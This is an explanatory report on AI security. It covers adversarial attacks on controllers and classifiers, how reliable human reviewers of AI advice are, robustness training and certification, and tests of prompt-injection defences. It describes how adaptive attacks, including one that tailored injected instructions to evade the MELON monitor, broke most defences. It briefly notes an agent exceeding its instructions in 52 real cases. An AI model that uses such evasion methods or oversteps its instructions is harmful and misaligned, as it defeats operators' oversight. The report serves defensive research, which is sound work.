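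The umbrella attack on camera drones exploited a control loop in which each move towards the umbrella set the starting point for the next frame. Most other evidence about such attacks is less direct. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) argues that errors spread from perception to decisions to physical actions and can build up over time. Its experiments attacked only still-image classifiers, so they did not measure any build-up.

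Many controllers learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that lead to good outcomes. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes attacks that continuously alter what the model observes from attacks that act only at chosen moments. It also cites evidence that attacks developed against one learning algorithm often work against another.

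Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, offer a way to calculate which action an adversary should try to force at each moment. A cyber-physical system is one in which computers control physical equipment. Their example is a simplified self-driving car with six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing and parking. The adversary wants the car to stop as soon as possible. In state *s*, he tries to force an action *a*†, and succeeds with probability *α*. If he fails, the car chooses an action *a* with its usual probability *P*(*a*|*s*). The probability that the car moves to state *s′* is therefore

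*α* · [*a*† leads to *s′*] + (1 − *α*) · Σ_*a* *P*(*a*|*s*) · [*a* leads to *s′*]

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The calculation gives the adversary a reward for reaching the target state and discounts rewards that come later. This makes the problem a Markov decision process, for which standard methods find the best action to force in every state.

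An adversary's best first action can depend on weaknesses that matter only later. Suppose the adversary can make the car decelerate with probability 0.9, and then force a full stop with probability 0.2. Alternatively, he can make it start parking with probability 0.5, and then force a stop with probability 0.6. If we ignore second attempts and anything the car does by itself, the chance of forcing a stop is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% by decelerating and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% by parking. An adversary who attacked the weakest model first would choose deceleration, the worse route.

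The outcome also depends on how the car is programmed. A fake obstacle may stop a car programmed to be cautious, while one tuned to keep traffic moving drives round it. The adversary might have to fake an obstruction across several lanes to stop the second car.

Choi and colleagues present this as work in progress. They did not attack a real or simulated car or measure any effects, and anyone using their software must supply the success probabilities. They also assume that the adversary knows all the car's states and that a failed attack leaves its behaviour unchanged, whereas in practice it might trigger an action that is neither the normal one nor the one the adversary wanted. The method could help a defender decide which component to strengthen first, but it doesn't show how vulnerable existing cars are.

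### Provoking an automated defence

Programs that defend computer networks are built to face an adversary, and some can act without waiting for a person. They may have little information to act on. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), CAGE 2, a simulation researchers use to train such programs, models a company network of 13 machines and gives the defender four bits about each, 52 in total. An adversary who could falsify the reports from one machine might hide an intrusion or make the defender act against a healthy machine.

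*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent such overreactions. The system learns from past network records which events tend to cause which others, and uses this to build a map of permitted steps. It can't take a disruptive action until it has completed the required stages of investigation. Two learned policies then assess each response, one trained to stop threats and the other to oppose interventions that may be unnecessary. Their disagreement feeds into a score that determines whether the system acts alone or consults a person.

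On CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. It also missed 3.9% of attacks. These figures are encouraging for ordinary conditions, but they are weak evidence about an adversary who watches what triggers a response and adjusts his traffic, because recorded traffic can't react to the defender.

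### Whether people catch the error

Designers often have a person review a system's output before it is acted on. This helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the machine, and for the right reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

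Horowitz and Kahn studied both in an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they made ten decisions, each within 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

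Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, their measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't show how often people followed bad advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and people who perform that badly have good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

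Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They analysed good and bad advice separately, using only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture. After adjusting for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the predicted probability of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

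Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered and took the survey three years later than the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but an adversary could exploit this by attacking a system with an excellent test record.

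Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. It covers 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 1,560). The same problem would make the rates for following wrong advice too low, since some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI.

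An adversary would create harder conditions than these, because he can choose cases that a person can't easily check, similar to the difficult rounds that Kahn and colleagues left out. The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. When an evasion attack on a baggage scanner succeeds, the scanner raises no alarm.

### Approving an agent's requests

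AI agents put people in a similar position many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. To find out what users miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester faced only one such command, so this decline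 compares different people, and those who click fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic published the study in support of auto mode, which had launched in March (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode uses a classifier to decide which actions may go ahead, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so engineers may be more careful with their employer's systems. Even so, the testers refused an obviously dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, so an operator shouldn't count on routine approvals to stop a prompt injection.

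In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch a manipulated output, a reviewer needs evidence that the adversary hasn't also manipulated. Suppose a security scanner misses 10% of weapons and an officer examining the images misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Then suppose a smuggler finds a way to fool the scanner every time, but not the officer. An officer who examines every image still misses only 20% of the smuggler's weapons, but one who examines images only after an alarm misses them all. Similarly, an analyst who reads only an AI assistant's summary of an incident can't tell that planted text has distorted it.

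Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs against automation bias encourage people to verify outputs independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can have the opposite effect. Anthropic applies a similar principle by removing the agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads, so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a harmful command.

Reviewers also need enough time to use the evidence. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds added time pressure but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. The number of requests probably matters too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect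 taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read a proposal when it is substantial and arrives less often.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse. There is less evidence for this condition, because participants in all these experiments were free to reject the advice or the command. The argument for it is that a good judgement has no effect if the rules override it. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause errors even if the soldiers themselves are unbiased. The parcel officer faces the same problem if the depot delivers every unreviewed parcel in the evening.

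A refusal or a failure to answer should therefore leave the system in a safe state. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list fail-safe defaults, independent verification and the separation of duties among the controls that protect an objective. For the depot, the safe default is to hold the parcel, but an adversary with enough decoys could then stop the post. An air-defence crew facing a possible incoming missile may have no safe default, because waiting could be as deadly as firing at the wrong aircraft.

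## What robustness means and how it is built or proved

Human reviewers and safe defaults limit the harm from a manipulated output. Engineers can also try to make the model itself harder to manipulate, and the usual measure of their success is robust accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change in a stated set *S*:

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ min over *δ* in *S* of [the model labels *x_i* + *δ* as *y_i*]

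The bracket is 1 or 0, so an input counts as a failure if any change in *S* is harmful. Clean accuracy is the same share with no changes allowed. *S* includes leaving the input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can try every change in *S*, so testers attack the model and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. A mathematical proof gives a lower limit. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers, lists both limits for one small network. The network withstood attacks on 32.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images and is proved robust on 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, is only 44.73%.

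A buyer learns almost nothing from the word "robust" unless *S* is named. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) tested three models hardened against small pixel changes on images with heavy simulated fog. The hardened models scored 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%, while an ordinary model scored 74.4%. The paper also reports that hardening helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but these three models would be the wrong choice for an operator whose cameras face fog.

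The shape of *S* also matters. The box used so far lets every value change by up to *ε*, which researchers call an ℓ∞ bound. An ℓ2 bound limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If *ε* is 8/255, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays inside the box, but the change has a length of 1.74, which exceeds an ℓ2 bound of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.4 satisfies that ℓ2 bound but is far outside the box.

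### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to raise robust accuracy. It minimises the average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each training image:

minimise over *θ*: (1/*n*) Σ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f_θ*(*x_i* + *δ*), *y_i*)

The inner maximum is the evasion attacker's problem, and the procedure solves it approximately, over and over, as the weights change.

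1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent on each image to find a change in *S* that makes the loss large.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and go on to the next batch.

The linear model with 1,000 features shows why adversarial training helps. An attacker who could change each feature by 0.1 moved its score by 1.0. In general, the worst change moves a linear score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a model that relies on five strong features with weights of 0.2, that sum is 1, so the same attacker moves the score by only 0.1. Ordinary training will still produce the model with a thousand faint features if it fits the data slightly better. Adversarial training includes the attacker's shift in the loss, so it favours the model with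 five strong features.

The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. Each attack step takes about as much work as an ordinary training step. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four hardened image models trained with a three-step attack, which makes each batch take about four times as much computation. Developers can't save much by weakening the attack, because the model may then resist only weak attacks. Hardened models also seem to need far more data. The current CIFAR-10 leader used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in the dataset's training set.

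### The leaderboard

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench's ranking. The figures for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, come from its software page on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. All the bounds are ℓ∞.

| Model | Dataset and bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
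|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| Leader, MIMIR Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Robustness has improved since Mądry and colleagues' model, but an attacker who knows the weights can still cause errors on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and two-fifths of ImageNet images. A change of 8/255 is only about 3% of the range from black to white, so these attacks are weak compared with what someone could do by taping printed patterns to real objects. The ranking has also slowed down, and Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the ranking's newest models date from 2024.

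RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found under attack, so a better attack can change the ranking. MeanSparse keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would put it first on CIFAR-10, but an attack adapted to its design cut that to 73.10%. To limit such drops, Croce and colleagues accept only defences that always give the same output for the same input, have usable gradients and don't run an optimisation while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder to carry out.

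High robust accuracy doesn't mean that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two hardened models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each of four models matched people's choices on its own contested pictures 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design forces the average to 50%, because a person who agrees with one model of a pair must disagree with the other, so these figures show only that no model did clearly better than the rest. Seventeen other hardened models, which allow a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

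### A guarantee from random noise

Croce and colleagues make an exception for random defences that come with a proof, and their example is randomised smoothing. It starts with any classifier, preferably one trained on noisy images. To classify an image *x*, the system makes many copies, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation *σ* to every value, classifies each copy and returns the commonest answer. This vote defines a new, smoothed classifier. Let *p* be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that the original classifier gives the top class under the noise. Then no change to *x* shorter than

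*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Length here is the ℓ2 length, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability *p*.

The noisy copies form a cloud around *x*, and an attacker who moves the image by a distance *r* moves the cloud with it. The worst case is an original classifier that gives the top class everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, with the attacker pushing the image straight towards that boundary. For the top class to have probability *p*, the boundary must lie *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from *x*. After the push, the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*). It drops to one half at *r* = *R*, when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. Any other arrangement of the classes with the same *p* leaves the attacker worse off, so the guarantee holds for every classifier, however large or complicated.

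If *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, with pixel values between 0 and 1, then *R* is about 1.16, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If an attacker makes a change of length 1, the top class still gets at least about 63% of the votes.

Now suppose the attacker puts a sticker in the scene that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5. That alters 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values, and the length of the change is

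√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43.3

This is 37 times the guaranteed radius. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of 0.5 to each of the three colour values of one pixel (length 0.87), but not of two pixels (length 1.22). More noise won't close the gap, because with *p* still at 0.99, covering the sticker would take a *σ* of 18.6, which would hide an image whose values only run from 0 to 1. A useful guarantee against stickers needs a different *S*, one that limits the area the attacker can cover instead of the length of the change.

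The system also has to estimate *p* for each image by sampling. If all *n* noisy copies get the same answer, *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*) with 99.9% confidence. It takes 688 copies to raise this lower bound to 0.99 and 6,905, about ten times as many, to raise it to 0.999, which extends the radius by only about a third, to 1.55.

The guarantee covers only the stability of the scanner's answer, which may be wrong. If a smuggler hides a knife so well that the smoothed scanner misses it under almost any noise, that wrong answer is still certified within a radius of 1.16.

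### Proofs about a particular network

Formal verification tries to prove a statement about a network without changing it, for example that every image in a box around *x* gets the same label. A verifier can return a proof, return a counterexample, or run out of time. A completed proof has no sampling error, unlike a guarantee from smoothing. Verification can also cover properties other than labels, such as whether a controller's output stays within safe limits for a whole range of sensor readings.

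Suppose a tiny network receives a number *x* between −1 and 1 and raises an alarm if its score is above 0. It has two units, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and its score is 1.5 − *a* − *b*. A verifier first calculates the range of each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so this method only shows that the score is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove that the alarm will sound. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, then *b* is 0, and if *x* is below 0, then *a* is 0. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, which proves that the alarm always sounds.

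This method is called branch and bound. Its drawback is that each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce over a billion. Good verifiers use most of their computation to tighten the ranges so that they need fewer splits.

An annual competition compares these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second, and PyRAT, from the French institute CEA-List and Université Paris-Saclay, came third. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100. The scaled scores therefore rank the verifiers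 but don't show what share of a benchmark's problems the best one solved.

The benchmarks included vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that has about 138 million weights in its standard form. This gives a rough idea of the largest networks people now try to verify. It doesn't show that verifiers can handle such a network for any bound a defender would care about, because a tool can time out on much of a benchmark. Each tool ran on a single rented machine with at most one graphics processor, and no benchmark could take more than six hours in total. Smoothing has no such limit on size, since it only needs the network's outputs.

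Even a finished proof has a small gap, because verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a statement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the original conditions exactly to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still give different results depending on how a computer runs the network.

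### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Hardened models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and research papers tend to obscure the size of the loss because they compare hardened models with each other. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, an unhardened version of exactly the same network design had a published accuracy. The average loss in clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 bound, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. With an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, the loss on CIFAR-10 was 4.0 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from older training recipes even where improved ones existed, so the true loss is probably larger.

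Some researchers think this loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues' *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), whose central theorem concerns an artificial dataset. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and an average of only *η* times the label.

With *η* = 0.1 and 1,000 weak features, a model that averages the weak features predicts the label correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that uses only the strong feature. But an adversary who can change every feature by 2*η* = 0.2 can move each weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and the averaging model is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its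 sign, and the model that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time.

No cleverer model escapes this. If *q* is the strong feature's reliability, any model with a clean error rate of at most *e* has a robust accuracy of at most

*e* · *q*/(1 − *q*)

The reason is that an attacked example of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. Genuine examples of class −1 sometimes look the same, and a model has to classify those as −1 to reach high clean accuracy. With *q* = 0.95, a model with 1% clean error can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

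But the theorem assumes that the adversary is strong enough to reverse the weak features and that the strong feature is unreliable. If the strong feature were always right, a model could use it alone and lose no accuracy. Photographs may well have such a feature, since people label them correctly with or without changes of 8/255. A function that is both accurate and robust at that bound therefore seems to exist, but it is not yet known whether training can find it.

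Bunzel cites a second theoretical result, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), that splits robust error into two parts. The first is ordinary error, and the second is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them over. For the CIFAR-10 leader, the parts are 6.3% and 20.0%. The split holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself show that accuracy and robustness conflict. Developers can use it to see where the errors are, and Zhang and colleagues used it to design a training method that trades one part against the other.

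Developers who reject the idea that accuracy and robustness conflict point out that larger hardened models often improve on both. Of two top CIFAR-10 entries from the same study, trained with the same amount of synthetic data, the smaller network has 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy, and the larger has 93.68% and 73.71%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. RobustBench's ImageNet table doesn't list that model, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with the leader's 59.68%. Wang also reports gains of about 13 and 14 points against kinds of change not included in the training.

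Bunzel's yearly figures only partly support this reply. Between 2019 and 2024, the average clean accuracy of hardened ImageNet models rose from 62.6% to 77.4%, and the gap between them and the best ordinary model shrank from 25 points to 14. But ordinary models benefit from scale too, and the top ten hardened models on each list still trail the best ordinary one by 5.7 to 21.2 points on average. The evidence suggests that much of the historical loss in accuracy came from too little data and computing power, and that an operator who uses a hardened model today will still lose some accuracy. For a baggage scanner, that means more missed weapons or more false alarms on the bags of people who aren't attacking it.

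### Why the guarantees stop at meaning

All these methods need an *S* that roughly matches the changes that shouldn't matter. For images, small numerical changes are a tolerable approximation of changes people won't notice. Text has no equivalent, because adding "not" changes only one token but reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve the meaning while replacing every token.

One approach defines *S* as a list of permitted substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four approved synonyms, there are 5²⁰ possible sentences, or about 95 trillion, and a verifier may be able to check them all at once by computing with ranges of values. But the guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, and an attacker can rewrite the sentence in other ways. The list may also allow substitutions that change the meaning, since "fine" can replace "good" in some sentences and "penalty"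 in others.

Another approach is to add noise to the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. The mathematical guarantee of smoothing still holds for these representations, but most points near a sentence's representation correspond to no text, and an attacker's paraphrase may lie far outside the certified radius.

Robustness is even harder to define for prompt injection, because the attacker adds whole sentences and the correct output isn't a fixed label. When the engineer's assistant summarises a supplier's email, the summary should change if the delivery date changes, but not if someone adds an instruction to send the threshold file. The new date may be the smaller edit in tokens, so no limit on distance can separate the change that should affect the output from the one that shouldn't.

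## How to test a defence

Developers have no workable proof of robustness against prompt injection, so they have to rely on tests. The strength of the evidence from failed attacks depends on what the attackers knew and how hard they tried.

### Known attacks and new ones

The easiest test to run, which researchers call a static test, replays a fixed set of known attacks. An airport could run one by packing 50 bags using tricks from old smuggling cases. If the scanner catches all 50, the airport has learned that those tricks no longer work, but little about a smuggler who knows which tricks the scanner catches and packs differently.

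Static tests also make a defence look stronger than it is, because they usually rely on attacks transferred from other models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) recorded 62 successful attacks on language models and replayed each one against three models. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the original target, but in only 11.8% against the other models.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. The rule that a tester should assume such an attacker goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Designs seldom stay secret, and a company can't replace a leaked design as quickly as a leaked password. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) follows the rule by assuming an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

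*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image-classifier defences published at leading conferences. A 2017 paper showed how to bypass ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Researchers have also repeatedly broken defences against poisoning and backdoors.

Image researchers at least had projected gradient descent, which takes little compute and finds errors better than any person could. Language models have no equivalent. The best-known gradient attack on them, GCG, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token string, and expert humans routinely do better. Many developers therefore relied on static tests or ran GCG unchanged, which Nasr and colleagues consider worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. An earlier warning came in April 2025, when Zhan, Fang and colleagues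 bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations, the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The researchers released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

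All four kinds of attack follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how well it worked, keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to write the next ones.

- The gradient attack was GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model got five tries per session and 32 sessions per task, and training adjusted its weights towards whatever had worked.
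- In the search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attack was an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose whichever attacks seemed most likely to work against each defence. The table gives the automated results, mostly as the share of attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded at least once.

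| Approach | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% each |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more each |
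| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Test that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 95% |
| Test that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed every time |

The search attack on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacking model knew how MELON worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. Without any information about MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time. Given a description of the defence, the attacking model wrote instructions that applied only when the agent wasn't summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

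The most striking figures are for the two prompting defences, Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request at the end. For both, Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates "as low as 1%" for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. Their detailed results, for 80 AgentDojo scenarios, are more mixed. Each cell below gives the success rate for static attacks, then for the search attack.

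| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained by its developers to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the static attack succeeded against Spotlighting 28% of the time. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in between 47% and 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting does seem to have helped that model, so the team's conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness is slightly too strong. But the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary considerably between runs.

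Prompt Sandwiching defends an agent by repeating the user's request. A typical attack on it presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the request does not help against that.

People did better still as a group. On 29 scenarios that both the search attack and the contest covered, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every one. These are the combined results of many people, so they don't show that the average participant was better than the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

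### What the study leaves open

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The search attack rarely needed its full budget, which weakens the objection an operator facing poorly funded criminals might raise that the test is unfair. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 queries.

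A more serious limitation is that the search attack had access to the agent's responses and, where there was a detector, the detector's confidence score. A smuggler who emails the airport engineer sees neither, unless he gets the same assistant and practises on it in private.

The team also tested most defences singly, whereas a company might combine several. They did pair the Meta-SecAlign model with each of seven other defences, which gives some idea of how combinations perform. The search attack still succeeded in 64% to 99% of scenarios. The team did not attack a complete product with filters, restricted permissions and human approval. They left out CaMeL and similar designs because these fix a plan in advance, which makes most of the chosen attacks impossible.

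The revised version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a reply. It describes the work as "an initial step" rather than a solution, and says that developers can combine it with filters and limits on what an agent may do. It reports a 1.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and tests against static attacks and GCG. These tests don't answer the criticism, because GCG is a general-purpose algorithm rather than an attack designed against this particular defence.

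Defences that enforce rules outside the model have done better so far. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed against it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the team used one handwritten attack template and a small model, and they say a stronger attack might succeed. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but ordinary code that checked each reply for secrets before the user saw it let none through in 15,000 attacks.

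### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 1% success rate is therefore far more worrying for an email assistant, which an attacker can easily try 100 times, than for a scanner at a checkpoint.

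A tester has the reverse problem. Suppose that *n* independent attacks have all failed. The true success rate might still be above zero, and the tester wants to know how high it could plausibly be. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A tester whose 300 attempts all fail can't rule out a success rate of about 1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 failures and no successes.

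These calculations can also be too pessimistic. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. As in CAISI's repeated hijacking tests, the likely reason for the difference is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others.

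### Attackers who learn

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. But an attacker who studies each failure can raise the chance of the next attempt, so early failures are a poor guide to later attempts. An attacker might learn which phrases a filter blocks from 50 hopeless attempts, then have an even chance of success on the fifty-first. The tester's upper limit also fails, because the 300 failures sample only the tester's own ideas, and an adversary may have better ones.

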